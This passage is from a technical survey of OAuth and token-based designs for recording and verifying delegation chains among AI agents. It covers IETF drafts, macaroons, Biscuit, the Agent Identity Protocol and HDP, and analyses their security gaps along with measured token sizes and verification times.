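The working group has since published a revised draft of its security advice, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, July 2026 version). The draft covers four other threats but has no section on the integrity of chains in token exchange. One of the four is the reuse of a user's consent for a client the user never approved, which also affects MCP servers that use one fixed client identity for everybody.

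The *OAuth Actor Profile*, an April 2026 draft by individual authors, gives more detailed guidance. A server that extends a chain must first validate the token that contains it and decide whether it trusts that token's issuer to identify the current actor. It must also decide whether the new actor may act for the user. It then adds the new actor as the outermost entry and copies all earlier entries unchanged. Each entry must identify the issuer or naming system behind the actor's name, which would distinguish two agents called "orchestrator". Every server sets a maximum chain length and must reject a longer chain instead of shortening it. The draft recommends support for at least four actors where chains cross organizations.

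These rules would prevent a server from silently dropping the orchestrator's name, but they only partly address Chhaya's concern. The server has to check that the specialist may act for Alice, but local policy determines what evidence is sufficient. The draft also warns servers not to treat earlier entries as independently authenticated, because only the token issuer's signature covers them. If one company's server recorded the orchestrator and another company's server later added the specialist, the search tool would receive only the second server's signature. The draft had an expiry date of 1 November 2026.

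A draft by Prasad and colleagues, dated June and expiring on 17 December, comes closer to the check that Chhaya wanted. It gives each task an identifier that stays the same through every exchange. An agent joins the chain when it acts towards another party, not when it merely receives a token. Before extending the chain, the server checks that the party presenting the token is the one it expects from the task's record.

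Their draft also addresses Lombardo's concern about disclosure, because some of the profiles hide earlier actors from the tool while the authorization server can keep a fuller record. A reviewer would then need that record from the server to find out who else was involved in a call. In three of the six profiles, the evidence for the chain is the authorization server's assertion. The other three add signatures by the agents. Two other drafts, McGuinness's *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (2026) and *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), also propose ways to make the record of each hop verifiable.

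## Delegation records signed by authorization servers

An authorization server can make a delegation chain verifiable by signing a separate record of each hop. The main alternative is a token that agents extend and sign themselves, without contacting a server. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose server-signed records because they see three gaps in the existing standards. First, the "act" claim names the agents but not the limits that applied at each hop. Second, only the authorization server writes the claim, so a delegating agent leaves no evidence of its own that it delegated. Third, a server has no standard way to pause a delegation and ask the user about it.

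Their remedy is a new claim called "delegation_chain", a list of records that sits in the access token next to "act".

### What a record contains

| Field | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| delegator_id | Required | The agent that passes on authority |
| delegatee_id | Required | The agent that receives it |
| delegation_timestamp | Required | The time of the hop |
| as_signature | Required | The authorization server's signature |
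| delegator_signature | Recommended | The delegating agent's signature over the same fields |
| scope | Optional | The operations delegated at this hop |
| delegated_policy | Optional | Finer limits, as a rule that a program can apply |
| operation_summary | Optional | A description for human readers |
| root_evidence_ref | Conditional | A pointer to the user's original consent |

To delegate the research, the orchestrator sends its token to the authorization server and names the specialist as the recipient. In the previous section, the specialist requested its own search token. Here the orchestrator makes the request, so it can sign the authority it delegates. The server must check that the orchestrator's token permits delegation, that the specialist is genuine and active, and that the requested scope fits within the orchestrator's. The token exchange standard does not require this last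 check.

Suppose that the specialist then needs French sources and passes that part of the search to a third agent, a translator. The translator's token for the search tool might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://search.example.com",
  "scope": "search",
  "iat": 1796427540,
  "exp": 1796428200,
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/translator" },
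  "delegation_chain": [
    {
      "delegator_id": "spiffe://example.com/research-specialist",
      "delegatee_id": "spiffe://example.com/translator",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1796427540,
      "scope": "search",
      "operation_summary": "Search French sources",
      "root_evidence_ref": "consent-417",
      "delegator_signature": "(signed by the specialist)",
      "as_signature": "(signed by auth.example.com)"
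    },
    {
      "delegator_id": "spiffe://example.com/orchestrator",
      "delegatee_id": "spiffe://example.com/research-specialist",
      "delegation_timestamp": 1796427300,
      "scope": "search",
      "operation_summary": "Research climate policy trends",
      "root_evidence_ref": "consent-417",
      "delegator_signature": "(signed by the orchestrator)",
      "as_signature": "(signed by auth.example.com)"
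    }
  ]
}
```

The newest record comes first. The agents' names follow SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software services, which lets the tool look up each agent's public key. The orchestrator delegated at 23:35 and the specialist at 23:39, which is also when the server issued the token ("iat"). A record must not be older than the one below it or newer than the token. Each delegation must also fall within the lifetime of the delegating agent's own token, and the server should reject a delegation time more than about five minutes from its own clock.

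The token names Alice as its subject, and "consent-417" points to whatever the company stored when she approved the orchestrator, but her approval has no record of its own. The token can also include the stored evidence itself. In the draft's example, a user clicked to let a shopping assistant "manage cart", and the assistant then delegated stock checks. The token contains the text the user saw and a note that the agents had interpreted it somewhat broadly, so a reviewer could judge whether the user would have agreed.

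The optional policy field could hold a rule against any search costing more than 100 cents. A limit on Alice's total spending is harder to express this way, because the server fixes the record before the first search and someone must then track what she has spent.

The draft also lets the server ask Alice for approval during a task. If the orchestrator has never used the specialist, the server should return a web address instead of a token. The orchestrator opens the address in Alice's browser, where she sees which agent would receive authority and what it could do. Once she approves, the orchestrator repeats its request. The server should also ask her to approve high-risk operations and delegations to another company, although a standing authorization can make this unnecessary. Without one, an overnight task could stop until Alice responds.

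### What the tool checks

When the translator's call arrives at 23:41, the search tool makes the five ordinary token checks and then examines the chain:

1. It verifies the authorization server's signature on each record. It should also verify the agents' signatures where they are present.
2. It compares the recipient in the newest record with the "act" claim and with the party presenting the token. All three must be the translator. Ideally, the translator also proves that it holds a key tied to the token.
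3. It checks that the records join up. The specialist received authority in the older record and passed it on in the newer one.
4. It checks the order of the times.
5. It checks that no hop widened the scope and that the final scope covers the search.
6. It confirms that the chain starts from a valid approval. The tool can ask the authorization server whether the orchestrator still holds a valid token from Alice, or accept the server's signatures as sufficient.
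7. It should check that nobody has revoked any of the agents' identifiers. One revoked identifier invalidates the whole chain.

The translator cannot delete or reorder records, because the signature on the token covers the whole list.

The draft states the third check backwards. Its rule compares the delegator in the older record with the recipient in the newer one, which here are the orchestrator and the translator. The rule should compare the recipient in the older record with the delegator in the newer one. A tool that followed the draft's rule literally would reject this chain and the two-hop example in the draft's appendix.

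A minimal record leaves out the scope, which then appears only in the token issued at each hop. The search tool receives only the last token, so it can't check whether an earlier hop widened the scope and has to rely on the server to have done so.

Token size is limited in practice because MCP clients send the token in an HTTP header, and proxies commonly cap headers at 8 KB. Liu and colleagues estimate 500 to 1,000 bytes per record and recommend at most five hops, so the records would take up to 5 KB. The token could instead contain a reference to a chain stored at the authorization server, but each call would then require another request.

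### What a dishonest server could still do

If only the authorization server signs the records, a dishonest or compromised server can fabricate any delegation history. It could record that the orchestrator delegated to the specialist when the two had never been in contact, and every check above would succeed. Liu and colleagues accept this risk for deployments that omit the agents' signatures, and say that such deployments need other ways to detect a compromised server.

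The orchestrator's signature prevents the server from inventing that hop, since the server does not have the orchestrator's private key. But the tool has to reject records without the signature, or a dishonest server can leave it out. The draft is also unfinished, because its list of request fields has no place for the agent to send its signature or the time that the signature covers.

The two signatures on each record do not cover the user's name or any link to earlier records. A dishonest server could therefore take the orchestrator's genuine record from Bob's task and put it in a token for Alice. The tool could detect this only if the record contains a consent reference that it can look up. The server could also drop the oldest record, so that the specialist appears to have received its authority directly from Alice. The tool can ask whether the specialist held such a token, but it would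 be asking the same server. Liu and colleagues write that two signatures stop a malicious server from forging delegations on its own, which is true of a single hop but not of the whole chain.

The draft covers only linear chains. Suppose the orchestrator gives the research to the specialist and the budget figures to an accounting agent, and both pass their results to a report writer that sends the mail. Authority reaches the report writer by two paths, but the list can record only one. Liu and colleagues leave this "diamond" shape to future extensions.

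### Six profiles for disclosing the chain

The actor-chain draft by Prasad and colleagues links the hops more securely. In its three "verified" profiles, each agent signs a statement before it passes a task on or calls a tool. The specialist's statement contains identifiers for the task and for Alice, the chain as the specialist sees it, the next recipient, the time, and a hash representing everything the server had accepted so far. If the server later attached this statement to Bob's task or removed the orchestrator from the history, the altered record would contradict what the specialist signed.

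The search tool cannot detect that contradiction when the call arrives, because the token it receives contains only a hash of the statement, in an object that the authorization server signed. A reviewer can check the statement later if somebody kept an exact copy, and Prasad and colleagues recommend that servers keep one. The statements in the verified profiles therefore cover the chain but mainly help with an investigation afterwards. The draft by Liu and colleagues lets the tool check the agents' signatures before it runs the search, although each signature covers only one hop.

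The three "declared" profiles, which rely on the server's word, assume that no agent colludes with its own authorization server.

Both kinds of profile come in three versions, which differ in how much of the chain the token shows. In Alice's original task, without the translator, the versions would work like this:

| Disclosure | Agents named in the search tool's token | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
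| Full | The orchestrator and the specialist | An emergency change to critical infrastructure, where every service must see who approved it |
| Subset | Those the server chooses, possibly none | A confidential review of a company acquisition |
| Actor-only | The specialist | A bank's payment pipeline, where each service needs to know only which service called it |

Full disclosure shows the tool's owner which agents Alice's company uses. Actor-only disclosure keeps this private, but the tool cannot block calls that came through the orchestrator. Subset disclosure lets the server choose which agents to show each recipient, and the tool may not infer anything about missing agents from what it sees. The server can also replace Alice's name with an alias that lasts for one task.

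The acquisition example does not quite work. The lawyers and analysts in it are not allowed to know who else contributed, while the chief executive needs to see more of the chain before approving the deal. But the antitrust lawyer who passes the matter to the chief executive can also read the token, and the draft forbids the server from including any name the lawyer is not allowed to learn. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave encrypted disclosure to later work. Until then, the chief executive would have to get the other names from the server's records.

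The authorization server sees the chain under every profile. Because the task identifier stays constant, two tools can also compare their logs and find that they served the same task, even if neither token lists an earlier agent. The profile cannot change partway through a task, so if Alice's company wanted actor-only disclosure for the search and full disclosure for the mail tool, it would have to start a new chain, with a new identifier, for the mail.

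The main contribution of McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile* is a consistent structure for the "act" claim across access tokens and the two other kinds of token described below. It also adds a label for the type of actor, such as "ai_agent" or "service", so the search tool could apply stricter limits to AI agents than to ordinary programs without recognizing each agent's name. The profile does not add hop records or agent signatures.

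### When the specialist works for another company

So far, one authorization server has issued every token. Now suppose that a research company runs the specialist and the search tool, and that it has its own server, auth.research.example. That server did not issue the orchestrator's token and has no account for Alice's agents. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to get from one company's server to the other's:

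1. The orchestrator finds out which authorization server protects the specialist, from the specialist's published details or from its own configuration.
2. It sends its token for Alice to its own server, auth.example.com, and asks for something it can use at auth.research.example.
3. Its own server returns an authorization grant, a signed statement addressed to the research company's server. In the draft's example it lasts 60 seconds.
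4. The orchestrator presents the grant to auth.research.example.
5. That server checks the signature and the intended audience, works out whom the grant is about, and issues an access token. If it cannot identify the subject, it must refuse.
6. The orchestrator uses the access token to call the specialist.

The specialist can then get a search token from its own server by ordinary token exchange. If the search tool belonged to a third company, the specialist would repeat the six steps with that company.

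The fifth step works only if the research company already trusts auth.example.com to make statements about Alice. Usually this means the companies have exchanged public keys. The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could use it. To reduce this risk, the draft suggests short lifetimes, single use and authentication of the client that presents the grant. It also recommends addressing each grant to one server, because otherwise the research company's server could present Alice's grant to a third company and obtain a token there.

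#### Translated claims

The two companies may know Alice by different names, so either server can add, change or remove claims passed between them. The draft calls this "claims transcription". In its example, johndoe@a.example becomes doe.john@b.example. A server may also remove details for privacy. A bank might tell a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not that the customer has a premium account. The servers have to check that a requested scope is no more powerful than the original token's.

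The draft deliberately does not define how to represent the translated claims. It requires no "act" claim, and it treats information about services that handled the request earlier as optional. The research company's search tool could therefore end up with this line in its log even if both servers followed the draft:

```
23:41:07  search  "climate policy trends"  caller: research-specialist, for customer-8812
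```

The orchestrator is missing, and only the companies' own records connect customer-8812 with Alice. This token is still better than one in the specialist's name alone, because a reviewer at least knows which customer to ask about. But the reviewer needs both companies' cooperation to reconstruct the chain.

Liu and colleagues propose "delegation_chain" as a format for delegation records that pass between domains. The orchestrator gives the grant to the specialist, which presents it to its own server, and that server must copy the chain into the access token. However, the draft contradicts itself about whose key the search tool should then use to verify the records. One section tells the tool to verify each record with the key of the server that issued it. Another has the second server re-sign the earlier records, so that the tool needs only that server's key. With re-signing, the tool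 could not distinguish a false record made by auth.research.example from a true one issued by auth.example.com. The agents' own signatures would remain valid as long as the second server did not change any field they cover, but even renaming an agent would invalidate them.

Prasad and colleagues set stricter rules for passing a token from one authorization server to another. The second server reissues the token without adding an agent, and in the verified profiles it copies the accumulated hash unchanged. If it gives Alice a new name, though, no agent's signature links the new name to the old one, so the server has to keep a record of the link and a reviewer has to trust that record.

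*Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a narrower case, in which two online services rely on the same identity provider (the service that signs users in). One service sends evidence of the delegation chain in its exchange request, and the server can issue a grant for the next service without making Alice sign in again.

### Enterprise-managed authorization and transaction tokens

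Many of Alice's tools may belong to outside companies that already let her sign in with her work account. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give this case as one use of their method. The client exchanges proof of her sign-in for an authorization grant, which the outside company's server accepts because it trusts her employer's identity provider. Alice doesn't have to approve the connection on a separate page for each tool.

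MCP's enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension, applies this pattern to tool servers. The employer decides centrally which clients may connect to which tools. This spares Alice a series of approval pages that she might click through without reading. As a result, her name in the token shows that she signed in and that her employer allows the connection, but it doesn't show that she agreed to let this agent use this tool.

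This pattern uses an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. Grants of this general type have no standard field for an actor, so a token obtained with one may identify Alice and the client but no other agent. The *OAuth Actor Profile* would add the "act" claim to these grants.

Transaction tokens are used behind the tool, for internal calls that belong to a single transaction. They identify the internal service making a request and describe the request's context. McGuinness illustrates the full sequence with an agent that books a business trip for a user also named Alice. The agent exchanges proof of her sign-in for a grant, then exchanges the grant for an access token at the booking company's server. The booking tool accepts the access token and trades it for a transaction token before calling one of its company's internal services. Alice remains the subject throughout. The transaction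 token is tied to the booking tool's key instead of the agent's, so the agent could not use it to call the internal service directly.

In the search example, a transaction token could carry Alice's name from the search tool to the research company's own index. It would not help with the orchestrator's hop to the specialist, which happens before the tool receives anything.

### Which of these are standards

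An individual draft has only its authors' support. An adopted draft is one that a working group has agreed to develop, and an RFC is a published document. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew or replace it.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange | RFC 8693, published in January 2020 |
| Identity chaining across domains | Approved as a Proposed Standard; awaiting publication as an RFC in August 2026 |
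| Transaction tokens | Adopted draft, OAuth working group |
| Identity assertion grant | Adopted draft, OAuth working group |
| Enterprise-managed authorization | Optional MCP extension, outside the IETF |
| delegation_chain | Individual draft, expires 8 December 2026 |
| Actor-chain profiles | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
| OAuth Actor Profile | Individual draft; the April version expired on 1 November 2026 |
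| Identity continuation assertion | Individual draft, expires 9 December 2026 |

Identity chaining, a draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, is well ahead of the others. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) lists the draft's approval by the IESG, the body that approves IETF standards, among the summer's milestones. In April, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, who guided the draft through the approval process, had already listed implementations in Keycloak 26.5 and from Okta, Auth0 and Ping Identity. WSO2 had some of the building blocks.

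The documents that would let a tool verify the chain itself are all individual drafts. Prasad and colleagues addressed an April version of theirs to the SPICE working group before submitting it to the OAuth working group in June. A tool's owner who wants to use "delegation_chain" now would have to agree on the details with the operator of every authorization server involved, and might have to change them when the draft changes.

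### New protocols or existing ones

People who work on these standards disagree about whether agents need a new protocol or a better combination of existing ones. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, identifies three different approaches. The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) describes how existing technologies could work together. It is an adopted draft of WIMSE, an IETF working group on the identity of software services. The other two proposals are both called AAuth, but they were developed independently and began as individual drafts. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 framework in 2012, proposes a separate protocol, which is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body.

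Identity chaining is the best argument for combining existing standards. It joins two published standards and adds almost nothing to them, and companies had built it before the IESG approved it. The owner of the search tool can keep the authorization server and most of the token checks already in place. Liu and colleagues also argue for keeping delegation records out of the basic standards, because including them would burden the many deployments that don't need them.

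The argument for a new protocol is that agents break assumptions made by OAuth's designers, such as that a person would usually be present to approve access and that the client would be an application somebody had registered. In September 2026 the OAuth working group held a series of meetings on whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. At one meeting, the group discussed a new way to tie tokens to a key so that a thief cannot use them. OAuth already has a method for this, but Schwenkschuster and colleagues note that bearer tokens are still the most widely deployed kind.

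Combining standards can also lead to incompatible implementations. In this section's drafts, the agent's signature, the scope in each record and the policy are all optional, there are six ways to disclose the chain, and the format for chains that cross between companies is undefined. Two companies could follow every document and still be unable to verify each other's chains. A single protocol with fewer options could avoid this, but only if enough companies adopted it, and they would probably have to run it alongside OAuth for years.

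The disagreement is hardest to settle for agents that meet for the first time during a task. Identity chaining requires trust between the two companies' servers to be set up in advance, and McGuinness calls such case-by-case configuration impractical for agents that discover tools as they go. A new protocol could standardize how such agents identify themselves and exchange keys. But the search tool would still have to decide whether to accept a statement from an unfamiliar company's server that Alice approved the task.

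## Tokens that each agent extends and signs

An orchestrator that uses server-signed records has to contact an authorization server each time it delegates. With an extendable token, it can delegate on its own by adding its limits to the token it already holds and giving the longer token to the specialist. The search tool verifies the longer token with a public key that it already has or can look up, so no authorization server takes part in the call.

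### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) described a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. The restrictions, called caveats, are conditions that must hold when somebody uses the token. A caveat might limit the token to reading, to one network address or to the next ten minutes. It can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that Alice is still signed in.

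A macaroon depends on a keyed hash function, HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short value that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose the search tool issues a macaroon to the orchestrator, which adds two caveats:

```
s0 = HMAC(K, "token 88")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = search")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time <= 23:50")
```

Only the search tool has K. It gives the orchestrator the token's identifier and s0. The orchestrator computes s1 and s2, then gives the specialist the identifier, the two caveats and s2. The specialist can add another caveat, using s2 as the key, but it cannot remove one, because that would require s0 or s1, which it cannot compute from s2. To verify the token, the tool repeats the calculation from K and compares the results.

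Anyone who verifies a macaroon this way needs K, and anyone who has K can create a token with any authority. This is harmless if the search tool checks only tokens it issued. But if Alice wanted one token for both search and mail, the two tools would have to share K, and each could forge tokens for the other. A macaroon also doesn't show who added a caveat, since every holder has the value needed to add one.

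Prakash makes the same objection to the shared secret, but is wrong to add that caveats are too simple for time limits or restrictions on a tool's parameters. Birgisson and colleagues give an expiry time and a range of permitted values as examples of caveats.

### Biscuit

The shared secret was one reason for developing Biscuit, according to Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021). Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a tool can verify a token without being able to create one. It is now a project of the Eclipse Foundation, which released version 6.0.0 in June 2025.

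A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. The issuer signs the first one, the authority block, with its private key. It also creates a temporary key pair, puts the temporary public key in the signed block and attaches the temporary private key to the token. To restrict the token, a holder writes a new block, creates another temporary key pair, and signs the block and the new public key with the attached private key. The holder then replaces the attached private key with the new one. Whoever receives the longer token cannot remove the last block, because that requires the private key that the holder replaced. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can extend it.

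The blocks contain facts and checks in a version of Datalog, a small logic language. A fact might be `right("search")`, and a check is a condition on the request. Every check in every block must pass. According to the Biscuit specification, the tool's own rules ignore facts from later blocks by default, so the specialist would gain no new rights by appending `right("email")`.

Biscuit is only a token format. It does not define how a tool finds the issuer's public key, where the token goes in an MCP or A2A message, or how a block should describe a delegation.

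### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, fills these gaps. For a single hop, which it calls compact mode, it uses an ordinary signed JWT. For longer chains, it uses a Biscuit token in which each delegation adds a block. An agent sends the token to an MCP tool in a separate header from the OAuth token. In A2A, the token goes in the task's metadata.

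AIP identifies agents in two main ways. A long-lived agent has a name based on a web domain, such as `aip:web:research.example/specialist`, and publishes its public key in a document at a fixed address on that domain. A temporary agent's identifier is its public key, so nobody has to look the key up.

The published document also contains a signature made with the agent's own key. Prakash argues that this would expose a forged document even if an attacker had taken over the domain. However, the tool takes the key for this check from the same document, so an attacker could insert a new key and sign the document with it. A tool with no record of the old key would not detect the change. Storing old keys would help somewhat, but agents are supposed to replace their keys about every 90 days, so a new key is not suspicious in itself.

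### Alice's token, block by block

The example below follows the encoding in the August revision of Prakash's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026). The revision prescribes the exact Datalog because independent implementations of the March version had diverged.

Alice approves the task at 23:30. A service at her company creates the authority block and signs it:

```
identity("aip:web:example.com/task-service");
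principal("alice");
right("search");
right("email");
max_depth(3);
budget_ceiling(500);
check if tool($t), ["search", "email"].contains($t);
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-05T00:00:00Z;
```

The token permits searching and sending mail until midnight, with a ceiling of 500 cents and at most three delegations. Alice's name is optional, and the company's service vouches for it. The signature proves that the service issued the block, but not that Alice saw or approved anything.

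At 23:35, the orchestrator appends a block for the specialist:

```
delegator("aip:web:example.com/orchestrator");
delegate("aip:web:research.example/specialist");
context("Research climate policy trends");
budget_ceiling(100);
check if tool($t), ["search"].contains($t);
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-04T23:50:00Z;
```

If the specialist now tried to send mail, the authority block's check would pass but this block's check would fail. The "context" field must state why the agent is delegating. The orchestrator declares the budget as a ceiling, and the token does not record how much the specialist has spent.

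At 23:39, the specialist creates a temporary agent to search French sources:

```
delegator("aip:web:research.example/specialist");
delegate("aip:key:ed25519:z6Mk...");
context("Search French sources");
budget_ceiling(10);
check if tool($t), ["search"].contains($t);
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-04T23:44:00Z;
```

The translator has a lifetime of five minutes, as the draft recommends for temporary agents. After the search, it could add a final block that reports the result and the cost.

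### What the tool checks

When the translator's call arrives at 23:41, the search tool goes through seven steps:

1. It verifies the signature on every block, starting from the issuer's public key.
2. It confirms that this key belongs to the issuer named in the authority block.
3. It counts the delegation blocks. There are two, and the limit is three.
4. It compares each block's tools, budget and expiry with those of earlier blocks, and checks that no block names a different principal from Alice.
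5. It checks that each delegation block gives a reason.
6. It evaluates all the checks against the requested tool, the time and the depth of the chain.
7. If the issuer publishes revocations, it checks that nobody has revoked a key in the chain.

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because the signatures prove only that successive holders added the blocks in this order. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, credits AIP with making narrower authority a property of the credential rather than only something the tool checks. That holds for the list of tools, where each block's check adds a restriction, but a tool that skipped step 4 would not detect a later block that raised the budget. Another project had a similar problem with Biscuit. Its design note, *adr 017 biscuit attenuation narrowing semantics*, has the verifier compare the blocks itself so that a block that widens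 authority no longer succeeds silently.

The order of the first two steps causes a problem when the tool deals with an unfamiliar company. The draft forbids the tool to read a block's content before it has verified the signatures, but the tool has to read the issuer's name to find out which key to fetch. In the March paper, the tool looks up the issuer first, which is safe as long as it treats the name as unverified until the signatures check out. The Agent Identity Protocol package avoids the problem in simple cases because it includes a proxy that sits in front of an existing MCP server, and the operator gives the proxy a trusted key when starting it.

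None of the steps establishes whether the search tool should trust the issuer. Anyone with a web domain can publish a key and sign an authority block that grants the right to search. The tool's owner still needs a list of accepted issuers and, if searches cost money, an account to bill. Prakash also notes that the token does not show what Alice is entitled to do, and leaves that to the tool. A macaroon avoids this problem because the tool that issues it sets what it permits.

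The prescribed encoding has no field naming the service that should accept the token, so it lacks the protection of OAuth's audience claim. AIP tokens are also bearer tokens, and the August draft forbids developers from claiming that verification proves who presented one. A dishonest search tool could therefore present Alice's token to another search service that trusts the same issuer, at least until 23:44.

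Tools can reduce this risk by also requiring an OAuth token. Prakash considers OAuth and AIP complementary, with OAuth authenticating the connection and AIP authenticating the chain. If the second search service required both, it would refuse the call because the dishonest tool would have no OAuth token meant for that service. For this to work, each service must also check that the OAuth token's subject is the last delegate in the chain. The draft does not include this check and relies on other standards to link the token to the caller.

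### Whose signature is on a delegation block

Prakash's paper describes the delegating agent signing each delegation block with its own key, and in the August draft the delegator also signs the block. If the orchestrator signed its block this way, the signature would be strong evidence that it delegated the research. But in Biscuit, a holder normally signs a new block with the temporary key that came with the token, so the signature shows only that somebody who held the token added the block.

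The published software appears to follow Biscuit's normal method. In the package's example, the delegation function takes the delegating agent's name but no private key, and the verification function takes only the issuer's public key. The draft's seven steps also don't include looking up the orchestrator's key to verify its block, or checking that the delegator in one block is the delegate in the block before.

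The delegators' names are therefore unverified. The translator could append a block stating that the orchestrator had delegated to an accounting agent, and the token would pass all seven steps. The tool's log would then include an accounting agent that never took part. The block could not add any authority, so the limits on the call would still hold despite the false history. The August draft overstates what a successful verification establishes when it includes the identity of every delegator and delegate.

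Biscuit's existing "third-party blocks" could fix this. In the reference library's source code (Eclipse Foundation, 2019), such a block carries an additional signature from a named key, so a tool can attribute the block's contents to the holder of that key. The orchestrator could sign its block with its long-term key, and the tool could compare that key with the one the orchestrator publishes. The additional signature also depends on the previous block's signature, so nobody could move the orchestrator's block from Bob's task to Alice's, a move that the agents' signatures in the "delegation_chain" draft do not prevent.

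The extra key and signature would take up about 130 bytes per block, and the tool would have to look up each agent's key as well as the issuer's. The benefit is smaller for temporary agents such as the translator, because the specialist generates the translator's key pair and so could sign as the translator too.

### Human Delegation Provenance

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a simpler design with the same problem. Its token, called Human Delegation Provenance, records who authorized a task and which agents took part but leaves enforcement to other software. The token is a JSON document containing Alice's name, a statement of what she authorized, the tools she allowed, how sensitive the data may be, and identifiers for the token and the session. Each agent adds a hop with its name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. Hops do not set limits, so the token has no place to record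 that the specialist may spend only 100 cents.

The issuer signs Alice's authorization. Each agent then adds a hop and signs it together with the issuer's signature and all earlier hops. If somebody changed the orchestrator's hop, that hop's signature and all later ones would fail verification.

The paper is inconsistent about whose key signs a hop. It first describes the agent that extends the chain as signing with its own private key, then adds that version 0.1 uses the issuer's key for every signature. Its limitations section confirms that a hop's signature proves only that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. The hop that names Alice's orchestrator is therefore about as good evidence as an entry in a log that her company signs. Dalugoda plans to give each agent its own key in version 0.2.

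Until then, the agents can get these signatures in two ways. They can ask the issuer to sign each hop, but then a service has to be online whenever an agent extends the chain, as with server-signed records. Or every agent can hold the issuer's private key, but then any of them could create a new authorization in Alice's name. The specialist belongs to another company, so Alice's company should not give it that key.

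HDP's verification does not detect the removal of hops from the end of the chain, although Dalugoda also claims that it will detect the removal of any hop. No later signature covers those final hops, and the issuer's original signature covers an empty list of hops. The specialist could delete its own hop and present the token as it came from the orchestrator, and all seven of HDP's verification steps would succeed. A translator that received the token from the specialist could also delete the specialist's hop. With a Biscuit token, the specialist could still present the version it received from the orchestrator, but the translator could not remove the specialist's block from the version it received.

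Verification needs only the issuer's public key, the current time and the session's identifier, so it works without a network connection. The agents receive that identifier by a separate route before the issuer creates the token. An outside search tool would have to get it that way too, because checking the token against an identifier taken from the token itself would prove nothing.

### Token size and verification time

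Prakash measured AIP on a single Apple M3 Max laptop, with 100 runs at each depth. Depth 0 is the authority block alone, and each delegation adds another block.

| Depth | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Verification, Python | Verification, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 | 940 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 1,172 | 1,316 | 0.248 | 0.403 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 1,696 | 0.315 | 0.516 |
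| 4 | 1,856 | 2,072 | 0.379 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 2,196 | 2,448 | 0.447 | 0.745 |

After the first delegation, each block adds an average of 341 bytes in Python and 377 in Rust. All twelve sizes are multiples of four, which is typical of binary data encoded as text (base64), so they probably include the encoding required to put a token in a header.

If growth continued at these rates, the token would pass these limits at the following depths:

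| Limit | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB (4,096 bytes) | Depth 11 | Depth 10 |
| 8 KB (8,192 bytes) | Depth 23 | Depth 21 |

A Python token would be about 3,901 bytes at depth 10 and 4,242 at depth 11. AIP allows three delegations by default, and Prakash recommends at most five, so Alice's token would be well within both limits. But longer explanations and more complicated policies would make each block larger, and an 8 KB limit often covers all of a request's headers, including the OAuth token. Above 4 KB, an agent may send a web address where the tool can fetch the token, but then the tool depends on the network again.

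AIP blocks are smaller than the 500 to 1,000 bytes per record that Liu and colleagues estimate for "delegation_chain". HDP tokens are similar in size to AIP tokens or somewhat larger. Dalugoda puts the size of a ten-hop token at 4 to 8 KB and its verification time at under 2 ms.

Prakash also timed calls to an MCP server on the same machine, 100 for each arrangement. A call without authentication took 0.301 ms on average. Compact mode added 0.222 ms and chained mode added 0.180 ms. The often-quoted figure of 0.22 ms therefore applies to compact mode, the single-hop format, which Alice's task could not use. Chained mode's small advantage may not mean much, because the slowest 1% of calls took equally long in both modes.

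In a more realistic test, an orchestrator delegated to a specialist and both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025. Over ten runs, the whole task took an average of 2,749 ms, of which creating, extending and verifying the token took 2.35 ms, or 0.086%. Even if the model had been ten times as fast, these steps would have taken less than 1% of the total time. Verification alone took between 0.65 and 2.34 ms and averaged 1.455 ms, several times as long as in the isolated benchmark. Ten runs are too few for a precise figure, but enough to show that the cryptography will not noticeably slow down an agent.

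Network requests could add more delay than the cryptography does. Prakash describes verification in these tests as purely local, but a search tool without a current key for Alice's company would first have to download the company's identity document. The August draft forbids tools from keeping such a document for more than five minutes, so a tool that Alice's agents used once a day would have to download it each time, while a busy tool could use each download for many calls.

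The package's description gives the overhead for two hops as about 2.3 ms with AIP and 20 ms with OAuth. The OAuth figure comes from a simulated token exchange, so it is weak evidence of the overhead with a real authorization server, which could be nearby or on another continent. Prakash lists a controlled comparison with OAuth 2.1 as future work.

### The rejection test

Prakash also ran six attacks 100 times each against AIP, plain signed JWTs and a system with no authentication. AIP rejected all 600 attempts.

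| Attack | AIP | Plain JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the token's scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| Using an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altering one character of a token | Rejected | Rejected |
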